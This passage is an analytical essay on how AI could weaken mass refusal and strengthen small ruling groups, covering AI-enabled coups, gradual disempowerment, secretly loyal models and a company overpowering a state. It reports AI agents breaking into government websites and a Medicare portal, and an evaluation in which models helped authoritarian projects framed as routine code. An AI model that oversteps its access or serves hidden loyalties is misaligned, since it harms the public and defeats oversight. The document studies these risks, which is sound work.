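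The expectation came largely from studies of international confrontations, in which researchers concentrated on presidents and their advisers. In other crises, 't Hart and colleagues found seven different patterns. Sometimes people on the spot take over, as East German border guards did when crowds pressed against the Berlin Wall in 1989. Sometimes agencies fight each other for control. Leaders may also freeze, insist that the problem belongs to someone else, or choose to leave a decision to others.

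Strict hierarchy can make a response worse. At the Heysel stadium in Brussels in 1985, police officers in the stands watched a confrontation between fans escalate for 25 minutes. Their instructions were vague, they could not reach their commander, and the rules did not let them contact anyone higher up. Thirty-nine people died. The article suggests that under severe time pressure, leaders of a rigid organization try to centralize further while their field staff are paralysed, whereas staff in a flexible organization act on their own. It also suggests that rivalry between agencies increases when there is more time. The examples illustrate these hypotheses but do not establish how common each pattern is.

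A small group may choose a policy and still depend on many others to make it workable. In the smallpox campaign, senior staff set the strategy but gave epidemiologists cash to spend at their own discretion. Beggars with smallpox kept travelling because they had to beg to eat, and WHO's regional administrators had rejected a proposal to feed and house them. An American epidemiologist, Stephen Jones, did so anyway and submitted a bill for 1,800 rupees. The programme later supported hundreds of families this way. Bhattacharya found from unpublished WHO correspondence that field staff often reinterpreted central orders to suit local conditions.

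### When a response outlasts the crisis

Stopping a crisis and preventing the next one may take different people. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, ask when crises lead to lasting rules, with a view to a future crisis caused by AI. Their paper, for the London institute Chatham House, identifies four factors:

- leaders present the event as a shared threat and not an isolated failure;
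- authority passes to people whom others accept as legitimate;
- laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist through which to act;
- the main participants have enough reason to keep the changes in place.

The paper draws these factors from three cases. The financial crisis of 2008 hit all the major economies, their officials understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the necessary powers. It led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in a single day. One security researcher was enough to stop it that evening, by buying an internet domain name. Britain then reorganized its defences against cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority to make them. COVID-19 officially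 killed more than seven million people but led to few lasting international arrangements, which the paper attributes to weak institutions, disputes over the origin of the virus and governments that put their own countries first.

Including a failure makes the comparison more useful, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially since the factors were drawn from those cases. COVID-19 harmed every major power, so shared harm is not enough. The paper also recommends crises with a clear cause, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol while researchers still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. The evidence for preparation is stronger. Chatham House notes that a full draft of the rules on HFCs was ready years before governments adopted them at Kigali in 2016. The swap lines and the smallpox searches also relied on existing organizations.

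### Weaknesses of the comparison

Most of the small-group cases are famous because they succeeded. Suppose ten crises met all the conditions for a small group to be enough, but small groups settled only five of them. A historian who studied only those five would conclude that meeting the conditions guarantees success. The failures of 1931 help a little, but they did not meet all the conditions. A better test would be a crisis that met them and still went badly, but the cases here include none. WHO's malaria campaign suggests what a list of successes leaves out, since it suffered repeated setbacks in the same years despite increasing funding.

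Participants also wrote much of the evidence. Henderson co-wrote the WHO smallpox history, and three former officials assessed the swap lines they had worked on. *International health and the limits of its global influence*, a study of the campaign in Bhutan, criticizes the "heroic tropes" in accounts of what the US Centers for Disease Control contributed. But insiders do not always flatter themselves. The WHO history includes a supervisor's own account of vaccinating a family by force.

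Ordinary people's contributions are harder to trace. The Federal Reserve's call left a transcript with names and votes, while a villager who told a searcher about a sick neighbour left at most a line on a form. According to Bhattacharya, the voices of local workers on short contracts are almost entirely missing from histories of health campaigns. This gap in the records probably biases the comparison towards small groups. The bias is smaller in the smallpox case than in most, because the searches produced counts of workers, houses and vaccinations.

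### Consent and coercion

A small group can be enough to handle a crisis without having any right to decide how. The Federal Reserve chose which countries would receive dollars through its swap lines, and people in the countries it refused had no say. Similarly, Chatham House notes that rich economies largely wrote the banking rules that followed, and poorer ones had to accept them. People who could block a measure may also stay quiet because they don't know about it. Few American voters had heard of the swap lines, and most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were building a bomb. A measure that succeeds because nobody objects has a much weaker claim to consent if the people affected never learned of it.

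Mass efforts are not necessarily more consensual. Both world wars relied on conscription, and the smallpox campaign used force against some of the people it was protecting. Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras (2017), in *Considering the “public” in public health*, argue that forced vaccination and quarantine in India stripped people of their human rights, and that many had refused for religious reasons. Bhattacharya describes force as the exception, but this is hard to check because he also found that nearly everyone involved later played down the role of the police and army.

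The best defence of compulsion is that a family with smallpox endangered its neighbours. This justifies isolating a patient, but it is a weaker reason to climb over a family's wall and vaccinate them by force, as staff did in Bihar, when the programme could instead post guards and bring food. Guards also restricted people's freedom, but only until the danger had passed, and they didn't require the family to go against its beliefs.

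Chatham House recommends that, for emergencies in which a few people must act quickly, special powers take effect only under conditions set in advance and remain subject to scrutiny and the courts. South Korea's constitution already had safeguards of this kind, but on the night the president declared martial law in 2024, they depended on enough lawmakers getting past the police to vote it down.

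## How AI could weaken or aid the power of large numbers

South Korea's constitutional safeguards worked in 2024 partly because many of the soldiers and police sent against the Assembly held back. A president with obedient machines in their place would have had much less to fear from the lawmakers who climbed the Assembly's fence. AI affects the power of large numbers mainly by changing whether anyone needs large numbers of people. In past crises they have contributed labour and service, money, compliance and refusal, and AI is closer to replacing some of these than others.

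### What AI would have to replace

To replace people's labour, AI would have to do nearly all the work that a state or an economy cannot go without. If a port replaced 950 of its 1,000 workers and kept 50 technicians to repair the cranes, those 50 could still close the port by striking, and they could organize more easily than 1,000. Similarly, in a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers would keep their leverage.

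AI has advanced much further in computer work than in physical work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, cites an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Even in Ukraine, where the army badly needs replacements for soldiers, ground robots in 2026 mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded.

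Armies have been quicker to use AI for desk work. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the US military's Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during strikes on Iran in March 2026. In Seoul, some of the most useful refusals came from people in jobs of this kind, such as the colonel who would not authorize the helicopters to fly. A state could automate these jobs well before it had robots that could clear a building.

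If AI reduced the need for workers, governments would also rely less on them for money, because much of rich countries' tax revenue comes from pay. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and the government taxes pay at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent. It collects 18 from workers and 8 from owners, so workers supply 69 percent of its revenue. If AI then doubles output to 200 but workers' share falls to a tenth, the government collects 6 from workers and 36 from owners. Its revenue grows from 26 to 42, but workers supply only 14 percent of it. No such shift had appeared in the American figures that Kulveit and colleagues cited in January 2025, which put workers' share of national output at around 60 percent for over a century. Money is probably the contribution that AI has changed least so far.

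States also depend on people to obey rules when nobody is watching, and AI can make surveillance cheap. The economist Lionel Page compares AI surveillance with the Stasi, East Germany's political police. Near the end of the regime, the Stasi had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants in a population of about 16 million, together about one for every 60 people, according to Page's *AI and democracy* (2026). AI could monitor everyone's messages with a fraction of that workforce, and without relying on informants who might keep quiet to protect a friend. Page also cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition technology.

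But surveillance only identifies the people who disobey. Someone still has to punish them, and doing so may deprive the state of what it wants from them, as Britain found with a thousand striking coal miners in 1942. The state depends on the workers whose compliance it monitors, because AI has come close to replacing only the informants who watched them.

To weaken the power of mass refusal, AI would have to make refusal harmless. A strike does no damage if machines can do the strikers' work. A crowd around a parliament fails if the forces sent to clear it never hesitate. Such forces would require machines that can control people at close quarters, and in 2026 armed robots had barely begun to fight without soldiers beside them. However, unarmed protesters would be easier opponents than the Russian army, so the failure of Ukraine's robot attack is little evidence of how such machines would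 perform against a crowd.

### Why states might stop serving their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think that replacing these contributions with AI would lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over economies, states and cultures as these come to depend less on human participation. Their argument about states is roughly as follows.

1. States need their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and they need people to staff their ministries, courts and police.
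2. This need gives governments a reason to educate people, extend rights and limit abuses. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonizing the security forces and the families they come from.
3. AI could do the work instead, and states that compete with one another will feel pressure to let it.
4. A government that no longer needs its citizens loses little by ignoring them, even if it still holds elections.
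5. Markets and culture will not make up for this, because AI weakens people's influence over them too, and whoever gains power in one area can use it in the others.

Nobody has to plot against the public for this to happen. Each ministry could adopt AI simply because it worked faster and cost less.

The world wars strongly support the first premise. The evidence for the second is more mixed. Mass armies led to higher taxes on the rich, but women's war work did not consistently bring them the vote, and political rights mostly outlived conscription. However, countries that gave up conscription still needed workers and taxpayers, so the fourth premise, on which the whole argument depends, has never been tested directly.

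The closest comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is with rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue. Their governments tax people lightly, which gives people less reason to take part in politics, and can use the oil or other outside money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Bahrain's monarchy, for example, survived a mass uprising in 2011, when oil supplied most of the government's revenue. But Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. Oil money may therefore be more dangerous where people have not yet won political rights, which would be reassuring for today's democracies.

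Oil revenue replaces people's taxes, but an oil state still needs people to pump the oil and guard the palace. AI could eventually replace taxpayers, workers and guards. The Gulf monarchies also show that being needed is not enough to win rights. Foreigners do most of the work there but have almost no political voice, partly because the government can send home anyone who causes trouble.

If people lost their wages, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Voters might defend this income as fiercely as they now defend pensions. But they would have only their votes, and they could not threaten to stop working if a government ignored an election.

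### Leaders who no longer need supporters

A leader who used AI to seize power could quickly end people's influence. A Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were unhappy with its rule.

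AI systems loyal to one person could remove this limit by taking over the work of all these people. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have no effect. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped, so supporters also have reason to worry.

The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in the areas that matter for taking power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought said these abilities were far beyond existing AI, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Since then, AI has come much closer to surpassing experts in intellectual work than robots have to replacing soldiers.

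Advanced AI would not automatically be loyal to a leader. Forethought expects pressure to make government and military systems follow the law, especially because many people would scrutinize them. But it fears that leaders would push for systems that put the leaders' orders first, and that rivalry between countries would lead armies to adopt them hastily. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law, but that current law might allow the government to program robot soldiers simply to obey the president.

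Unlike gradual disempowerment, this danger requires someone who wants to seize power, so the remedies are different. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This rule could stop an ambitious president, but it would not help a population that had slowly become unnecessary.

### A hundred people and a hundred copies

The protection that comes from needing many people can be put into numbers. If an order needs n people, and each independently refuses with probability p, the chance that all of them comply is

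(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each person has only a 2 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop the order.

| Who has to carry out the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| 10 people | 0.98¹⁰, or about 82% |
| 100 people | 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13% |
| 100 people, if the order can survive up to four refusals | about 95% |
| 100 copies of one AI model that always decide alike | 98% |

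An order that needs all of a hundred people to comply will usually fail, even though almost all of them would obey it. The third row shows how much this depends on each person being essential. Commanders normally have replacements, and a few are enough to remove most of the protection against such an order being carried out.

Real people do not decide independently either. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to argue that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. This discourages soldiers from refusing first. But once refusal begins, it can spread quickly, as it did through the Petrograd garrison in 1917.

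Copies of an AI model are a much more extreme case. If all hundred copies receive the same order and decide alike, they will all comply 98 percent of the time and all refuse the other 2 percent. An average of two in a hundred refuse, the same as for people. But people's refusals are scattered, so at least one person refuses most orders, whereas no copy refuses 98 percent of them. If a developer instead trained the model to refuse such an order 98 percent of the time, the copies would block it more reliably than a hundred people who each refuse 2 percent of the time.

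How alike do copies really decide? Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this for factual questions. They had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers, and calculated how many independent forecasters the group was worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies hardly raised that figure. The correlation was lower, at 0.40, across models from four different families, and ten agents would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

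These models were small and were answering questions about popular misconceptions, not deciding whether to obey, so the figures cannot simply go into the refusal calculation. But larger models do make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though some of the questions may have leaked into their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

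This affects Forethought's advice that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. The advice is sound, but three suppliers may provide fewer than three independent judgements. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

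Preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers its trainers prefer, may add to the problem. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model and found that this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Companies use this kind of training to make models behave well, but it may also make the models more alike.

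### Training a model to refuse

Copies of Anthropic's model, Claude, are likely to behave alike, and the company has tried to make that uniformity work against a power grab. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such attempts have required, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

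The document forbids Claude from giving any help to the most flagrant attempts to seize control of a society. In other cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts and elections, and is acting openly. The absolute rules cover only Claude's own actions, so they bar it from assisting a coup but don't require it to stop one. This limits the harm Claude could do by misjudging a situation.

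MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, say that AI systems' willingness to refuse authoritarian requests is one of the things that will affect how concentrated power becomes. *The Dictatorship Eval*, a March 2026 test of five leading models, suggests that this willingness is uneven. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google resisted many direct authoritarian requests, while Grok and DeepSeek refused relatively few. But all five were very compliant when the request looked like routine programming, even though the surrounding code made its authoritarian purpose fairly plain. The Manhattan Project similarly kept its workers from objecting by giving them tasks that made sense on their own.

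An AI model that always refused to help a ruler repress people would protect them only if the ruler could not get another capable model that would obey. A ruler who needs a hundred soldiers has to find a hundred people willing to follow orders, but a single obedient model can be copied a hundred times. One company's decision to build a model that refuses is therefore a weak safeguard unless other developers do the same.

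The constitution also leaves out military models, whose refusal might matter most. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that models for the US military would not necessarily receive the same training. Abiri calls this an extraordinary admission, since the document compares Claude to a conscientious soldier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow the kind of human disobedience that mattered in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1983, for instance, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a warning of American missiles as a false alarm because he did not believe it.

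A dispute in early 2026 tested what restrains a government in practice. In February, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 4 March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to a University of Oxford expert comment (2026). Anthropic sued. Despite the designation, the military kept using Claude in the strikes on Iran because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly.

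In this dispute the company's managers, not the model, refused, and they relied on a contract. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that such decisions should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. A company can also rewrite its principles when they become expensive. An article in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because a real one limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and this document is not meant to do that. Both criticisms concern who should have authority over the model. They do not show that training it to refuse is useless, and a public body that took over the task would probably want many of the same refusals.

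### Help for citizens

AI can also give ordinary people abilities that once required money or staff. Page suggests that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which might make politicians more careful. He cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true statements from false ones. They improved about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so the study supports AI as a useful source but doesn't show that it is better than search.

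AI could make more of a difference in work that few people would do by hand. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, whose software, Rosie, checks legislators' expense claims and flags suspicious ones for the public. Someone still has to act on what the software finds. As Page notes, citizens benefit only if their AI serves their interests rather than those of the company that made it.

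AI may also decline to help people get around unjust rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model versions from seven families on invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most of the 1,290 cases, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or should have allowed an exception. One case involved a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to get around such rules, often after recognizing what was wrong with the rule.

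Many of the cases concerned landlords, employers and schools, so the result does not measure how often a model would fail to help a dissident. It does show a weakness in training models to respect rules in general. A model trained this way would obstruct someone planning an illegal coup, but also people resisting a government that had taken power and rewritten the law.

Easier participation also has dangers. The political scientist David Altman studies votes that citizens can force by collecting signatures, and he regards these votes as a safety valve for public anger. AI can draft the proposal, find likely supporters and tailor the arguments to each of them. Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes a hypothetical European country in 2029 where AI does all this within days for a proposal to deport undocumented migrants. Thousands of fake online personas argue for the proposal,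 it passes with 58 percent of the vote, and violent protests follow.

The scenario is fictional, but the loss of information it describes could happen. A government that receives a million signatures can normally infer that many volunteers cared enough to collect them. If software runs the campaign, the same number of signatures is much weaker evidence of how strongly people feel or what they would do if the government ignored them. Altman would rather see AI support public deliberation, and proposes watermarks on AI-made content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits. These measures would make fake supporters easier to detect but would not increase anyone's commitment to the cause.

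### Organization and leverage

The tools that Page and Altman describe make it easier to find people, inform them and run a campaign. Olson gave the difficulty of these tasks as one reason large groups fail to act. His other reason, that one person's contribution makes no visible difference to the result, still applies. AI might help a little with this by tracking pledges and showing members that others have kept theirs. But an organization that forms in a day may be fragile, which is one of Chenoweth's explanations for the fall in the success rate of nonviolent campaigns.

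Organizing also matters only if the group has something to withhold or some way to obstruct. Earlier cases show that organization and this kind of leverage do not always occur together.

| | The authorities need what the group supplies | The authorities can manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Organized | Betteshanger's coal miners won most of what they wanted in 1942 | Bahrain's protesters lost in 2011 to a monarchy with oil money and foreign troops |
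| Not organized | British munitions workers in 1942 could have stopped a great deal, but only together | Workers whom AI had replaced one at a time would have neither means |

AI could help people organize, while AI that does their work makes their government depend on them less. Both can happen to the same people at once, so a country could have more petitions, better-informed voters and larger protests, and its government could still have less reason to respond to any of them.

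In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that predictions of disempowerment by AI underestimate how people would react. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recent resistance to AI includes strikes, hunger strikes, and attempts to corrupt training data. Many of the workers now at risk from AI are highly skilled, which may help them organize. Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions, makes a similar point about unemployed graduates.

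Jedlička is right that people rarely accept such losses quietly, but his examples are weaker evidence that resistance will succeed. He concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they expect that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had much effect. Who is right therefore depends largely on whether people act while others still need them.

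In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They acted while the studios still needed writers to make their programmes. Jedlička expects more workers to act early like this, because people respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has already happened. The wage model in *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason for doubt. If pay rises during the first years of automation, most workers will have little reason to strike until employers can do without them.

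## How AI could strengthen or divide small governing groups

If AI made governments less dependent on workers and soldiers, the people at the top would still depend on one another. Central bankers, ministers, legislators and company heads can restrain each other as long as each controls something the others need. AI could help them solve shared problems faster, but it could also let one of them manage without the rest.

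### Coordination and domination

Institutions coordinate when they need one another's help and each can refuse to give it, whereas one dominates when it can go ahead whatever the others do. The simplest way to tell which is happening is to ask how much a refusal would hinder the others. If the ECB had declined to pass on dollars in 2008, the Federal Reserve would have had to vet European banks itself, so it had reason to listen to the ECB. The ECB still had less leverage, because it needed dollars more urgently than the Federal Reserve needed help distributing them. Countries that asked for a swap line and did not get one had no leverage.

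A small group can make decisions without dominating others. Only ten people voted on the swap lines, but Congress could have ended the programme and could summon the chairman to answer questions about it.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes an extreme form of domination, in which a small group uses AI to disempower most people and becomes entrenched in power. Elections might still continue. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, described such a future to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits, and voters go along because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The oligarchs might coordinate closely with one another while dominating everyone else.

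### What officials use AI for

Central banks and regulators have so far used AI mostly for staff work. Michele Bullock, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that the bank used AI to make its staff more efficient but not to set policy. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its employees an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Some employees told CNN in July that Elsa invented studies, so they had to check its answers.

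Monitoring is a more ambitious use. The UN Environment Programme uses AI to find large methane leaks in satellite images, then alerts the government and the company concerned. In October 2025 it reported that the share of alerts receiving a response had risen in a year, but only from 1 percent to 12 percent. By contrast, emissions of a CFC banned under the ozone treaty fell soon after scientists reported them in 2018. Those emissions broke a binding limit, whereas most countries' promises to cut methane are voluntary. AI can make violations easier to find, but governments still have to agree on what counts as a violation.

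AI could also help institutions combine what they know. Criminals often move money through several banks, so no single bank sees the whole pattern. In a 2023 test on artificial data, the Bank for International Settlements found that pooling banks' information and analysing it with machine learning could detect up to three times as many complex money-laundering schemes as the usual checks within each bank. The gains may be smaller in practice, because criminals would adapt and banks have to obey privacy laws. Unwillingness to share data may be a greater obstacle than the analysis. In 2009, Bernanke could not tell Congress which banks had received dollars because he lacked the foreign central banks' records, which better software would not have supplied.

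Shared forecasts might make agreement easier too. American interest in limiting CFCs faded in the early 1980s when estimates of future ozone loss fell. A more stable forecast that all governments trusted could have kept them working on the problem. But governments that relied on the same few AI models would also share those models' mistakes, and the forecasting errors of leading models are already highly correlated.

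### How AI could divide officials

Unequal access to the best models could upset the balance between institutions. Suppose a president's office could draft and test a hundred versions of an emergency order overnight, while the legislature's committee had a few lawyers and a week to respond. The committee would keep its legal power to object but might not find flaws in the order in time. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Qureshi, Hadshar therefore proposed that several branches of government should have the best AI systems, along with new AI tools for making sense of events. Nobody has shown that this would keep the branches in balance, and a legislature with an excellent model still cannot examine documents the executive withholds.

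Officials may also have to make decisions too quickly to consult each other. The Federal Reserve's committee had time for a conference call in September 2008, but a cyberattack run by AI could require a response within seconds. Officials can prepare by agreeing beforehand what a system may do on its own, much as the committee authorized a subcommittee to open swap lines. Power then shifts to whoever writes the advance instructions, and an official who would have objected during the crisis may not get the chance. The Federal Reserve's members relied on an oral understanding about the subcommittee's limits. An automated system would need written limits, which are harder to set for a kind of crisis nobody has seen before.

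If governments rely less on outside experts, ties between them could weaken. In Haas's account, the ozone scientists gained influence because ministers could not judge the chemistry themselves. A minister with a capable AI model can get an answer without calling a scientist. Page expects AI to help laypeople deal with experts by making knowledge easier to get, and an official facing a company's lobbyists might benefit in the same way. But the ozone scientists also knew their counterparts abroad and at DuPont, so governments and companies that distrusted each other could hear the same explanation from people they did trust. If each government consults its own model in private, it may be better informed but have less in common with the others.

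Private companies may hold information that officials need. In mid-2026, AI agents made by OpenAI accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). In June, another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Governments have no view of what AI agents are doing comparable to the Federal Reserve's in 2008, when it could see the dollar shortage directly in the New York market every morning.

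### Whether a company could overpower a state

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, takes this dependence to its extreme. Her argument runs as follows.

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. AI already finds flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to repair them, and the same may become true of fraud, propaganda and drones.
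2. Several companies now have models of similar ability, so a government can use one company's model to guard against another's.
3. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in ability.
4. Only the leading company's AI could then defend anyone against that company's AI, and the police and the military would depend on it.
5. The company could sell the government a model that was secretly loyal to its chief executive. It could also keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

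The third step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader's advantage is

2^(L ÷ D).

| Time for ability to double | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

These rates are illustrative, not Cotra's forecasts. The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at three months, although rivals might shorten it by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff.

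An AI company that is far ahead in software may still be unable to overpower a state. Its data centres would stand on land that a government controls and use electricity that the government could cut off. Designing a weapon is faster than building the factory for it, and officials might notice the factory. The government would lose these advantages if it already depended on the company's AI for its defence, or if it found out too late how capable the company's private model was. Cotra's argument is therefore more persuasive when a government has let itself become dependent on the company than when the two enter a sudden contest.

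A reader of her article thought it much more likely that the government would take full or partial control of the AI companies, with the executive branch deciding how their models behave. That would prevent a company from dominating the state but could help a president dominate everyone else.

Cotra says that keeping several companies evenly matched, the obvious remedy, would leave each of them less time to make its models safe because the race would be close, and that nobody knows how to keep them even. She is more interested in two other rules. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would need to verify compliance with both.

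The first rule would limit a company's private advantage, but it would also put the most dangerous models on the market as soon as the company began to use them. The second rule addresses what Forethought calls secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve someone other than its apparent owner. This rule is weak if the law itself favours the ruler, which Davidson warns may happen with robot soldiers.

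### Forethought's estimate

In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter carried an attempt to put numbers on such dangers. Its author, nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The figure rests on two assumptions: superintelligence arrives this century, and researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both will happen would get

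0.5 × 23 percent = 11.5 percent

from this source, and would have to judge the remaining cases separately.

National leaders account for most of that 23 percent. nonplus thinks it would most likely come about in one of two ways: an autocratic country pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or a democracy's leader forms an alliance with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of a company add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates these routes lower because officials in the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in. Cotra's scenario describes how officials might fail to do so, and the two analyses differ mainly on how much a government would notice and how soon.

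The estimate combines the author's intuitions about the overall risk with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake that a single guess would hide, but it does not supply evidence about any of the parts. The author gives wide ranges, and there is little expert opinion to compare them with, since 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts only a few dozen people working to reduce this risk.

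The assumption about alignment helps separate a human seizure of power from an AI one, but real cases may involve both. Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, lists the complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, and would be hard to classify at the time. A president who used a mostly obedient AI might or might not end up in control. Some people also think some concentration of power would be useful, because somebody has to stop the spread of AI that can design weapons. That is an argument for strong enforcement, but it is not a reason to free the enforcers from courts and elections.

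Neither of the two largest routes is inevitable. An autocracy would first have to catch up, because the companies that Cotra describes as close together at the front, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. An alliance between a president and a company would still need many other people to help or stay silent, unless AI had already replaced them. Given this second route, one test of any current agreement on AI is whether someone outside the executive branch and the companies can see what they are doing and stop it.

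### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, about 20 technology executives and investors had lunch at the White House. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, appoint a safety team, hire an external auditor and have an independent committee receive the auditor's reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

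On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits each company only to "aim" to have a committee of its board meet by that January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

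The accord is a very narrow form of elite coordination, involving six companies and a few officials. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch, but Microsoft did not sign. Congress, foreign governments and Chinese developers have no part in the accord, and Görgen complains that the countries of the global South can only watch.

Little besides their reputations binds the companies to the accord. It is, in its own words, "morally binding", and no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty under it. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of consequences for companies that broke the accord but did not specify them. Ordinary law still applies, and a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. The public deadlines have some value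 because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important.

The companies themselves are the most likely to obstruct the accord, since each can leave it or interpret its promises loosely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company's board will provide the oversight, and he controls a majority of the votes that elect Meta's board. Congress could replace the accord with a law, and a court could order a company to change its conduct. But the accord gives neither Congress nor the courts any of the auditors' information, so it offers no protection against a president and a company working together, which nonplus considers one of the most dangerous routes.

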